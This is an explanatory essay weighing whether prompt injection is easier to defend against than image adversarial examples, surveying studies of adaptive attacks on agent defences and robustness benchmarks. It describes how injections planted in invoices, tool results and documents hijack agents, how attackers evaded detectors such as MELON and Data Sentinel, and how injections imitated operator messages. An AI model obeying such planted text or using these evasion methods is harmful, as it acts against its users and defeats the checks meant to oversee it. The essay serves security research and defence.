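# Is prompt injection easier to defend against than image adversarial examples?

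## Image adversarial examples, prompt injection, and the inference from one to the other

An image adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually in ways too small for people to notice, so that a machine-learning model misreads it. In a prompt injection attack, a third party places text in an email, a web page or a file, and the language model that processes it acts for the attacker instead of the user. Researchers have tried to defend image models since about 2013, with little success. Prompt injection was named only in 2022, and it has become more serious as companies have turned language models into agents that browse the web, send mail and move money on a user's behalf. Many security researchers expect prompt injection to be as hard to defend against as image adversarial examples. Others think the comparison is misleading and that prompt injection is the easier problem.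 Much of the disagreement comes from imprecise definitions of each attack and of what would count as a defence.

### Adversarial images

In the standard illustration, a good classifier correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. Adding a faint, carefully computed pattern makes the same classifier label it guacamole with 99% confidence, although people can see no difference. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, used this pair in a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2024). He admitted that nobody gains anything from this particular error, but he cared about the example because it shows how badly a model can behave when someone looks for its mistakes.

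Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for the picture and δ for the change. A norm-bounded perturbation is a change whose size stays under a cap ε by some stated measure. The most common measure, the L∞ norm, takes the largest change to any single pixel value. A classifier is robust at *x* if its label for *x* is correct and

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon.$$

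This research often uses two image datasets. CIFAR-10 has tiny images in ten classes, and the usual cap is 8/255, which means the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes, and the usual cap is 4/255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which the classifier meets the condition.

Real attackers rarely respect such a cap. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this but defend the cap because an exact definition makes a claim of robustness falsifiable, and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

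The difficulty is that this must hold for every δ. The same guide compares a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion inputs, which a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of telling apart. But an attacker searches for failures instead of trying changes at random, and neural networks make the search easy. To train a network by gradient descent, a developer computes which way to change each internal parameter to lower the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is), takes a small step that way, and repeats. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and does the same calculation for the pixels, but steps in the direction that raises the loss. After each step, he pulls any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit. This procedure hardly ever fails against an ordinary network. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image models, a normally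 trained network labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly without an attack and 0.00% under attack.

Computing a gradient takes white-box access, meaning that the attacker can inspect the model's internals. Limiting him to black-box access, where he can only send inputs and see outputs, does not reliably protect the model, because a perturbation computed on one network often fools another. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*) computed perturbations on freely available image models, using a technique from 2016, and then sent the pictures to six commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They made the systems mistake one person for another, or accept sexual imagery as harmless, in 22% to 100% of attempts, depending on the system and the goal. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise defenders to assume a white-box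 attacker from the start. Designs leak, and a defence that works when the attacker knows the full design will also work when he knows less.

Researchers still disagree about why almost every picture has a violation so close to it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of cats vary along only about 20 dimensions, but the set of all inputs that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" has about 3,060 by one of their measures. A region that fills nearly the whole space runs close to every point in it, so a picture of a dog always has a "cat" point nearby. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy, as the hypothesis predicts.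 That is only a correlation, and the derivation linking dimension to distance covers a toy model made of ellipsoids.

### Adversarial training and a decade of broken defences

The defence that has lasted best is adversarial training, which feeds the attack back into the training process. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over training pictures. Adversarial training solves

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big],$$

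where *L* is the loss and *y* the correct label. One reads it from the inside out. For each training picture, an attack searches for the permitted change that does most harm, and the training step then adjusts the model so that it gives the right label even there. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, a study from OpenAI, name two drawbacks. The method costs a great deal of computation, and the developer has to know in advance the set of changes an attacker may make. For pixels under a cap, that set takes one line to write down.

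Most other defences have fared much worse, usually because they stopped static attacks but not adaptive ones. A static attack existed before the defence, and the defence's designers reuse it for testing. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use, since earlier researchers tuned those attacks to earlier defences. Many defences distort the gradient, so the standard search fails even though the adversarial images still exist. An attacker who notices this can estimate the gradient another way, or optimise a different quantity, and break the defence.

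In his 2024 talk, Carlini demonstrated an attack on a defence published that year at one of the leading security conferences. The defended classifier had 92% accuracy on clean images. When he ran the designers' own attack, which should have lowered accuracy, it rose to about 100% on the sample he used. He then changed one character in the code so that the search ran in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

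Many published defences against image adversarial examples have been broken. Carlini's 2019 slides, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, list defences by conference and year from 2016 onwards and mark one after another as broken. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) evaded ten detection methods. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and broke six completely and a seventh in part. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen more. On an early edition of the RobustBench leaderboard, two defences from respected conferences of 2019 and 2020 kept less than 0.3% accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks. A few methods do come with proofs. Randomised smoothing, for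 instance, classifies many noisy copies of an image and chooses the most common label, which gives a mathematical guarantee, but only for small changes.

Adversarial training has made measurable progress, but the gains have slowed. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the method from the best-known 2018 paper reaches 44.04% robust accuracy. By late 2020 the top leaderboard entry had reached 65.87%, a gain of about 22 points in under three years. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top entry this July was at 75.28%, with no entry newer than 2024, so the next four years added only about 9 points. On ImageNet at 4/255, the top entry reaches 62.12%. A model not on the leaderboard did better in 2024. Zaremba and colleagues cite this network, which has about a billion parameters, was trained on some five billion examples, and reached 71%. That still seems to be the highest published figure.

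Even these numbers somewhat overstate how well the defence works. Testers cannot try every permitted change, so they run the strongest attacks they have, and a better attack can only lower the figure. The defence also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. The ImageNet model with 62.12% robust accuracy labels 78.80% of them correctly, against 91.0% for the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison.

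Carlini said in 2024 that the field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made "very limited progress". Zaremba and colleagues quote a harsher version in which the field "got nowhere". The milder wording fits the numbers better, because accuracy under attack has risen from 0% to 71%. But a five-year-old can do the task, and models still get about three in ten pictures wrong after changes that hardly anyone would notice.

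### Prompt injection

A language model receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and any document it has fetched as one sequence of text. Developers train models to prioritize their own instructions and the user's over anything in the document, but this is a learned tendency, and the model has no hard barrier between instructions and data. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023) attributes language models' vulnerability to hostile text to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from whatever the input contains. The paper is about attacks that make a model give unsafe answers, but the same ability allows a paragraph planted in a document to give an agent a new task.

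Untrusted content is anything an agent processes that neither its user nor its developer wrote or approved. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which the security firm PromptArmor posted instructions in a public Slack channel and got Slack's AI assistant to reveal confidential data from private channels. The victim had done nothing improper. This distinguishes prompt injection from a jailbreak, in which users themselves try to make a model break its developer's rules.

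For example, a user might ask an email assistant to pay an attached invoice. In case A, the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. In case B, the invoice contains no instruction, only a false account number that sends the money to a thief.

One can state a condition for agents that matches the one for classifiers. Let *u* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted content, *A*(*u*, *d*) the set of actions the agent takes, and *P*(*u*) the set of actions the user has authorised. The agent is robust for the request *u* if

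$$A(u,d) \subseteq P(u) \quad \text{for every } d.$$

This means that the agent's actions stay within what the user authorised, whatever the untrusted content contains. Like the condition for image classifiers, this condition must hold for every input the attacker could choose, so it is also difficult to test. But there is no ε here, so the attacker may write any text that fits into the document. The agent also has to use *d*, whereas the classifier was supposed to ignore δ. For example, an assistant paying an invoice has to read it to find the amount and the payee.

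Case A violates the condition plainly, since a request to pay a bill does not authorise anyone to export a mailbox. Case B depends on how one spells out *P*(*u*). If the user authorised a payment to the supplier, the agent has overstepped. If the user authorised a payment of the attached invoice, the agent did what it was told, and the invoice was false. Some writers restrict the term prompt injection to planted instructions, which would leave case B out. It belongs in the discussion all the same, because the attacker uses the same route to rob the same user, and a defence that looks only for planted orders will find nothing in it. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar line for pictures. In their attacks the model answers honestly about something that is not there, while a prompt injection subverts the instructions that the model follows. (Attackers can also hide orders inside pictures, a route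 that combines the two problems.)

### What it means to defend

Much of the talk about "solving" prompt injection runs together three aims that call for different evidence.

Worst-case robustness means that the condition holds against every possible attack. In case A, no wording of the invoice would get the inbox forwarded. Image researchers set themselves this standard and have not met it. Testing cannot prove that a defence meets it, and can at best show that skilled people tried hard to break the defence and failed.

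A more modest aim is to lower the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches his goal. A defence that cuts this rate from 40% to 2% is useful, but how useful depends on how often attackers can try. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini said that if a model keeps 70% accuracy under attack, he will try four times, and one of the tries will probably work. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 76%. Similarly, if a company's assistants process ten thousand hostile invoices a year, a success rate of 1% means about a hundred thefts.

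Much of the published evidence on prompt injection concerns this rate, and AgentDojo is among the test beds researchers use most to measure it. Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich released it in 2024. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency, where an agent uses tools to carry out 97 ordinary tasks. In 629 test cases, the data a tool returns also contains text planted to serve an attacker's goal. When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the simulated world to see whether the user's task was done and whether the attacker's goal was met. Case A fits this design well, since it is easy to check whether any mail went to a stranger. But the result depends on which texts the testers plant. A low score for a static attack is weak evidence of how an adaptive one would do. Image researchers took several years to learn this and had to withdraw many confident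 claims along the way.

Limiting damage is a different aim, because it assumes that some attacks on the model will succeed. In case A, the attacker may control the model completely and still fail to get the inbox if the software around the model refuses to send mail to unknown addresses or asks the user first. This is system-level isolation, in which ordinary programs outside the model limit what untrusted content can influence. Isolation can do little for an image classifier, because its only output is a label and the wrong label is itself the harm. An agent causes harm through its actions, which software can block.

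### The inference

Set out as an argument, the pessimistic forecast runs as follows.

1. After more than ten years and thousands of papers, nobody has made an image classifier robust in the worst case, even against attackers confined to tiny and exactly measured changes.
2. Prompt injection poses the same kind of problem: a neural network, trained by gradient descent, has to behave correctly on every input that an adversary can devise.
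3. Where the two problems differ, the differences do not help the defender.
4. Therefore prompt injection will resist defence at least as stubbornly as adversarial images have.

Rando and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues, both writing in 2025, are among those who have pressed this line of thought for language models.

The claim about images is solid for worst-case robustness, chiefly against attackers with full access to the model. Some partial defences may still be useful.

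Prompt injection and image adversarial examples are the same kind of problem for the language model taken alone. But an agent consists of a model and the software around it, and the condition on *A*(*u*, *d*) applies to the agent's actions. Someone could accept the whole record on image adversarial examples and still expect to stop case A by never giving the assistant the ability to forward an inbox. So the conclusion does not follow from these premises for limited damage. Case B is harder to stop this way because the harmful action is a payment, and the user asked for a payment.

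Most of the disagreement is about how the two problems differ. Some differences clearly favour the attacker. Adversarial training needs a description of the permitted attacks. For images, "no pixel changes by more than 4/255" is a complete description, but nobody can write one for all the misleading content an invoice might contain. Zaremba and colleagues compare the resulting state of jailbreak defence to whack-a-mole, because developers train against known attacks until somebody finds new ones. Optimists point out that an injected instruction must have a meaning, that a model can take into account who wrote a text and why, and that an assistant with one narrow task has few good reasons to follow a third party's instructions.

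Carlini was less sure of the inference than those who cite him sometimes are. After the 2024 talk, someone suggested to him that discrete text will be easier to defend than continuous images. He agreed that this might make things much easier, because an attacker can adjust around a million continuous values in a picture, while a prompt has perhaps a thousand words, each drawn from a fixed vocabulary. He was more worried about testing. He said he could tell within two days whether a new image defence worked, but he did not think anyone in the world knew how to do the same for a language model.

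## The case that prompt injection will resist defence as image attacks did

Carlini's doubt about testing is part of a larger argument he later made with three co-authors at Anthropic and ETH Zurich. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers were, and that another decade of work may achieve as little as the last one. Most of the evidence for this argument comes from an experiment in which a larger team, including Carlini and his co-author Florian Tramèr, broke twelve published defences.

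### Harder to define, to solve and to evaluate

Rando and colleagues list seven difficulties and go through six research areas to see which of them apply. Prompt injection has six of the seven, the same six as jailbreaks. (The exception concerns where one piece of training data ends and the next begins, which matters mostly for privacy.)

The complaint about definitions is the weakest part of the case. Testing a jailbreak requires someone to decide whether an answer is harmful, and people disagree about that. An injection attacker usually wants a particular action, such as an email to a particular address, and Rando and colleagues concede that testers can often check for it directly. But testers lack a realistic environment. An agent needs tools, files and an inbox before anyone can attack it, and these take a lot of work to build, so many researchers simulate them crudely and have a second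 language model judge whether the attack worked. That judge makes mistakes, and attackers can fool it too. If a defence contains a filter that works much like the judge, it will block the attacks the judge would have counted and get a near-perfect score, even if the attacks the judge misses still succeed.

AgentDojo's coded checks avoid this, and they are enough for case A, the stolen inbox. In case B, the false account number, code can check where the money went, but someone must first decide which payees the user had authorised.

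It is also harder to measure how much a defence reduces an assistant's usefulness than how much it reduces an image classifier's accuracy. Accuracy can be measured on a fixed test set, but an assistant does an open-ended range of tasks. Measuring only resistance to injection is not enough, because an assistant that refused every task would resist every injection.

The complaint that text attacks are hard to search for has more force. The search for adversarial images works because pixel values can change gradually. Text cannot, since no word is a small step from "invoice" in the direction the gradient indicates. Attack programs can use the gradient only as a hint about which tokens (words or pieces of words) to swap, and then try the swaps. Rando and colleagues describe this as close to random search, and when they wrote, people still found stronger attacks by hand than any program did. Agents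 make the search harder still, because they may call several tools before doing any harm, and the researcher often cannot inspect the steps in between.

A weak automatic attacker also hurts the defender, because adversarial training can only be as good as the attack it uses. Without a strong attack, developers train their models against the injections they already know.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) measures how hard it is to find a working injection, using 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo. One attack used gradients, which require white-box access. The other had only black-box access and used GPT-5 to write an injection, look at the agent's response and revise. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the gradient attack succeeded 24.1% of the time and the black-box attack 45.2%. It would be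 very surprising for a black-box attack to do better on images, where white-box access makes success nearly certain. Against GPT-5 itself, the black-box attack succeeded about 5% of the time, although in 30% of cases at least one of four attempts worked.

Injections that Hofer and colleagues optimised on small open models did not transfer well to GPT-5, whereas image perturbations that Zhang and colleagues computed on freely available models fooled commercial systems. So Rando and colleagues describe a real difficulty in searching for attacks. It leads evaluators to overrate defences, but it also makes criminals succeed less often. Pessimists must therefore assume that skilled people, or better programs, can find attacks that the optimisers miss.

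The main complaint about evaluation is that companies update closed models and the filters around them, often without saying so. Someone who fails to reproduce a published attack a few months later cannot tell whether the attack was always weak, the company has trained the model on it, or a new filter happens to catch it. When Rando and colleagues wrote, few open models used tools well enough to serve as a stable substitute. Later tests on open models show that this problem has eased.

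A failed attack is hard to interpret even when the tester has the model. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a new way to train agents against injection, claims robustness only to static attacks. Its developers also tried an adaptive attack, a published program that learns from its successes, but against most combinations of model and defence it never had a success to learn from. They did not count this as evidence of robustness, because a search that never gets started can't show whether a defence works, and they call adaptive robustness an open question. Their caution supports Carlini's doubt about testing.

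### The argument from an unbounded input space

Rando and colleagues emphasize that nobody has set limits on what an injection may look like. It can be any length and sit inside harmless text. It can lead the agent gradually away from its task over several steps. An attacker can put it in almost any field that a stranger can fill in.

The cap on image perturbations was artificial, but it gave researchers a common problem and one leaderboard. Rando and colleagues call robustness under the cap necessary but not sufficient for real security. It is necessary because a model fooled by tiny changes will also fail against an attacker with fewer limits. Prompt injection has no agreed toy problem like this. Researchers could, for example, limit planted text to a hundred tokens, but Rando and colleagues admit that the field has mostly preferred to study attackers without such limits.

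They argue that if researchers cannot make progress on "carefully scoped, formal problems", there is little hope for the broader and vaguer ones.

The point about tiny changes compares two attackers facing the same classifier, so it does not establish that forecast. Prompt injection targets an agent rather than an image classifier, and the texts someone might plant in an invoice do not include faint patterns on a photograph of a cat. The forecast therefore rests on track record. Researchers chose the image problem for its simplicity and did not solve it in ten years of work, so one should not expect them to solve a related problem that lacks the features that made the first one simple. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the image problem really being the simpler one.

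An attacker has fewer options when planting a paragraph of text than when adding invisible noise to a tiny picture, but in both cases there are too many to check them all. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. Under the usual cap of 8/255 on changes to each value, each can take up to 17 settings, which allows up to about 10^3780 versions of the picture. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a text has to be about 750 tokens long to have as many possible versions.

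Adversarial training needs a complete description of the permitted attacks. The cap on image perturbations provides one, but nobody has one for prompt injections. The argument is better in this form because it explains why defences break on new kinds of attack. However, it applies only to defences that work by making the model behave well on every text, and not to limits on what the agent can do, which need no description of the texts.

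### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, released in October 2025 and presented at USENIX Security in 2026. Developers had mostly tested their defences against fixed lists of attack texts or weak optimisers. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used a lot of computation.

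The attacks fall into four families, which all follow the same loop. The attacker generates candidate texts, scores them against the defended system, and uses the promising ones to produce the next batch.

- **Gradients.** The program swaps tokens in the way described above. The team used this against only one defence and found it brittle.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Here a language model without safety training writes the attacks. For each target it had 32 sessions of five tries, with the defence's response and a score after every try, and the team then adjusted the model towards whatever had scored well. It also received the methods section of the paper that had introduced the defence.
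- **Search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, and another model graded each result from 1 to 10. The program kept a varied pool of candidates, so that it would not spend all its effort on one idea. It could query the defended agent up to 800 times per case, but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes in an online contest with 40 challenges.

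The twelve defences fall into four groups. Prompting defences change the text around the untrusted content. Spotlighting marks that content to help the model tell it apart, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it, and RPO targets jailbreaks. Training defences change the model itself. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train it to ignore planted instructions, while Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks. Four defences are filters, separate classifiers that look for malicious text. Protect AI's filter, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small fine-tuned models, and Model Armor is a commercial Google product. The last two defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on something the attacker does not know.

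The search attack ran on 80 cases from AgentDojo. The table gives the share of cases in which the attacker succeeded, first with AgentDojo's standard static text and then with the search, and the share of ordinary user tasks that the defended agent completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static → search | GPT-5 Mini, static → search | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 74% |
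| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 58% |

In the best-known result, the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against the two prompting defences, Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, where static attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time. The static attack's success rate depends on the model. On MetaSecAlign 70B, a version of Llama 3.3 that its developers had already trained against injection, the search raised the success rate against Spotlighting from 1% to 99%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack already succeeded 28% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting adds nothing to an undefended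 model. Most of their figures support this, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. They warn that results vary considerably between runs of the search, so that gap may be partly luck.

The training defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2% on static AgentDojo attacks, but the search raised it to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past StruQ, mostly with text that imitated messages from the system's operator, and succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers on a jailbreak benchmark. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early adversarial training for images, which used precomputed perturbations and failed as soon as attackers computed new ones. Image models gained lasting robustness only from training that searched for new attacks at every step.

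The search attack received the filter's confidence score after each try. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded in at least 90% of cases against three of the four filters and in 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but an agent using it finished only 39% of its ordinary tasks, against 74% without it. Many of the successful injections read like routine office procedure, with no sign that the writer wanted to override the user, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also catch a lot of real mail. Human attackers found 123 successful injections even in the strictest setting.

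MELON runs the agent twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the material the agent has retrieved. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the material and not from the user, so MELON raises an alarm. On Llama 3.3 70B, an attacker's model searching for injections got past this defence in 76% of cases without knowing that MELON was there. Once it had the paper and the code, it soon wrote injections that took effect only during the user's real task, and its success rate rose to 95%.

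Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word to repeat while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the text has probably hijacked it. An attacker's model got past this test by redefining the terms of the assigned task rather than replacing the task, so that a model sorting messages by mood ended up sorting them by whether they were spam. The hijacked model scored over 80% on the attacker's task, about as well as without any defence.

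The contest is the most worrying evidence for anyone who hopes that attacks will keep requiring a lot of effort. The participants together succeeded in all 29 cases that both they and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of them tried independently and the program had one run at each case. Among the people who tried every case, the best succeeded in 75%, and two others did worse than the program.

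### How far the twelve results reach

A 95% success rate in this study means that in 95% of cases at least one of up to 800 attempts succeeded, with the attacker getting feedback after each, not that 95% of hostile emails would work. The contest also recorded the share of individual submissions that worked. In the MELON challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it, a large reduction that still let some attacks through. These rates are rough because the contest rewarded short attacks, which led participants to resubmit trimmed versions of texts that already worked. On some challenges the rate was higher with a defence than without one.

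The relevant figure depends on the attacker. The contest rate is closer to what a thief could expect if he sent a single false invoice to a company he knew nothing about. If he could open an account with the same assistant and practise on it in private, his success rate would be closer to the search rate. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who can practise this way and who also knows how the defence works. Image researchers assume knowledge of the defence too, for the same reasons.

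Even on that assumption, the study covers less than "twelve prompt injection defences failed" suggests. RPO and Circuit Breakers are jailbreak defences, and the tests of StruQ and Data Sentinel involved no tools and so no harmful actions. That leaves eight defences tested on an agent with tools. The search attack ran against them on four underlying models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign 70B. The human contest used ten models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. The search attack's 80 test cases came from AgentDojo's office, Slack and travel settings. Nasr and colleagues left out its banking setting, which they considered less realistic, so the study has little bearing on attacks like case B.

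The table shows each defence alone on a general-purpose model. The closest test of a layered system added an outside defence to MetaSecAlign 70B, which already has its own defensive training. Attacks on that combination succeeded 99% of the time with Spotlighting, 84% with MELON and 64% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues also report that their attacks still got through when they combined several guardrails. This is evidence against stacking imperfect detectors, but not against systems that restrict what the agent may do. The team left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail against them in most of the chosen cases. They say such designs are not a complete solution, since they suit only some tasks.

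Other groups have obtained similar results with less effort, though usually with smaller effects. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues got past eight injection defences in 2025, with more than 50% success against each. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, describes how AI coding assistants read a defence's code, worked out its assumptions and wrote attacks tailored to them. This raised success rates by up to 50–60% against Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defence, DRIFT. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the strongest attack's success against Qwen3-4B, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% to 41.8% once attackers could adapt.

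Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, object that Nasr and colleagues often had a person guiding the attacks, so others can't repeat the tests or run them at scale. In their own attack, a language model proposes an injection, learns only how often it succeeded, and gets a small number of tries. Each injection has to work for many different user requests, as a real attacker's would. On a GPT-4o Mini agent, PIGuard stopped every static attack but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. That is well below the 49% to 71% that Nasr and colleagues measured on other models, presumably because both the attacker and the target model differ.

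Four of the five defences that had nearly stopped static attacks on this agent failed to some degree. The exception was Progent, which limits the tool calls an agent may make. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split after more than 20,000 adaptive attacks aimed at extracting secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and the only one that held was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user received it. Narisetty (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, says only that the results are consistent with enforcement outside the model being harder to attack.

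These studies are strong evidence against calling a defence robust because it stopped a fixed list of attacks. They do not show that every defence must fail. Nasr and colleagues say that a test can break a defence but never prove it sound. The twelve broken defences also come from one period, and most were lightweight additions to a model that someone else had trained.

### Stronger attackers and stronger models

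Two of the pessimists' premises have become less convincing since 2025: that people find better attacks than programs do, and that developers can train only against attacks they already know.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to write injections, using about as much computation as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. The attacking model may alter one tool result, or a few unimportant files, in another model's task. It tries an injection on the defending model, sees the result and revises. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task, and both improve together. Automatic checks reject attacks that no outsider could have carried out. On scenarios from a public injection contest held in late 2025, the attacking model succeeded more often than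 the human contestants had.

This is the min-max scheme of adversarial training applied to text, and it is what Nasr and colleagues said was missing from the training defences they broke. OpenAI has used precursors of GPT-Red in training each production model since GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 the company's most robust model to date, but say that robustness "remains far from solved". The scheme does not give the defender the missing description of possible attacks. With images, the inner search covers a known set nearly as well as anyone can. With text, the defending model learns to resist whatever attacks its opponent finds, and a different opponent may find others.

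Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind have since put the forecast to a harder test in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. By autumn 2026, the older tests barely distinguished between models. Texts that had worked in Gray Swan's public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. To find out whether the problem was solved, Kurakin and colleagues built a stronger attacker. It consists of sixteen agents in eight teams, which share notes and a ranking of the best attempts so far, and make up to 320 tries per case in total.

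They tested it on 100 simulated tasks. In one, a user books a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the agent enter made-up readings in a health log. The attacker's goals are deliberately harmless, so a model cannot pass just by recognising danger. The results probably overstate the risk of serious theft, because a model that would log a false blood pressure reading might still refuse to forward the user's emails. The Gemini models also ran without the protective software that normally surrounds them.

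With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, every model failed by the standard of worst-case robustness. The most robust target was Argon, which resisted in 87% of cases when the attacker had 150 tries and 66% when it had the full 320. At 320 tries, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10% of cases, and Gemini 3.6 Flash and the open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each resisted in 1%. The gap between 3.8 Flash and Argon is much larger than any recent yearly gain on RobustBench, but they are different classes of model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the pace of progress.

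The attacker's ability made a great difference. Argon resisted every attempt within 150 tries when the weaker Gemini Flash models attacked it. Attackers also did better when they could learn from earlier cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 35% of the time against an Argon attacker that started with no known strategies and learned none between cases. When that attacker could record each successful strategy and use it on later cases, resistance fell to 5%.

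Image researchers have a standard attack close enough to the worst case that they can roughly treat a classifier's accuracy under it as a property of the classifier. Argon's 66%, by contrast, was measured against one particular attacker with 320 tries, and a better attacker can only lower it.

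## The case that prompt injection is the easier problem

Optimists can accept that attackers broke all twelve defences and still reject the forecast, which depends on prompt injection sharing the features that made images hard to defend. They dispute that similarity by pointing to six differences. Some people who described these differences were writing about jailbreaks, so each one needs to be checked separately for prompt injection.

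- An injection has to mean something, and a detector might notice the meaning. Nobody can add imperceptible noise to text, as *Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) points out, and Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, caught the machine-made attack strings of the time with simple filters. This helps only if attackers cannot write a working injection that looks like ordinary mail.
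- Models can reason about provenance, which means where a text came from and what authority its source has. Zaremba and colleagues have made the case for reasoning as a defence, but it would have to survive text written to mislead the reasoning itself.
- An assistant usually has a narrow task, so a planted instruction should look out of place. Designers of task-alignment defences, which compare instructions or actions with the user's request, rely on this. They would have to show that attackers cannot disguise the instruction as part of the task.
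- Software around the model can limit the damage. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, estimates that about 95% of the time the real flaw is what developers let the model do after an injection. Isolation would have to cover the harms that matter and still leave the agent useful.
- The defender has an easier goal. An image classifier must be right about every picture, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain behaviour. Rando and colleagues report this view about jailbreaks. For injection, it would have to hold even though the same action can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it.
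- Attacks on text are harder to find. Carlini and Jain and colleagues have both said so, and Ashwinee Panda, a researcher at the University of Maryland, told Communications of the ACM that choosing words to mislead a model is harder than changing a few pixels. The difficulty would have to last as attack programs improve, and it would have to stop people as well as programs.

Rando and colleagues answer the argument about the goal, along with three broader objections to their pessimism, in their paper's "Alternative Views" section. Some researchers say attacks on language models look harder to stop only because the field has moved from a toy problem to real security. That is a fair objection to treating slow progress as proof of difficulty, but it gives no reason to think injection is easier.

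Others point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may generally be true for average-case attacks, but they see barely any improvement against worst-case ones. Later tests by Kurakin and colleagues only partly support this view. Every model failed in some cases, but Gemini 4 Argon resisted a very strong attacker far more often than the others did, so the improvement isn't limited to average-case attacks.

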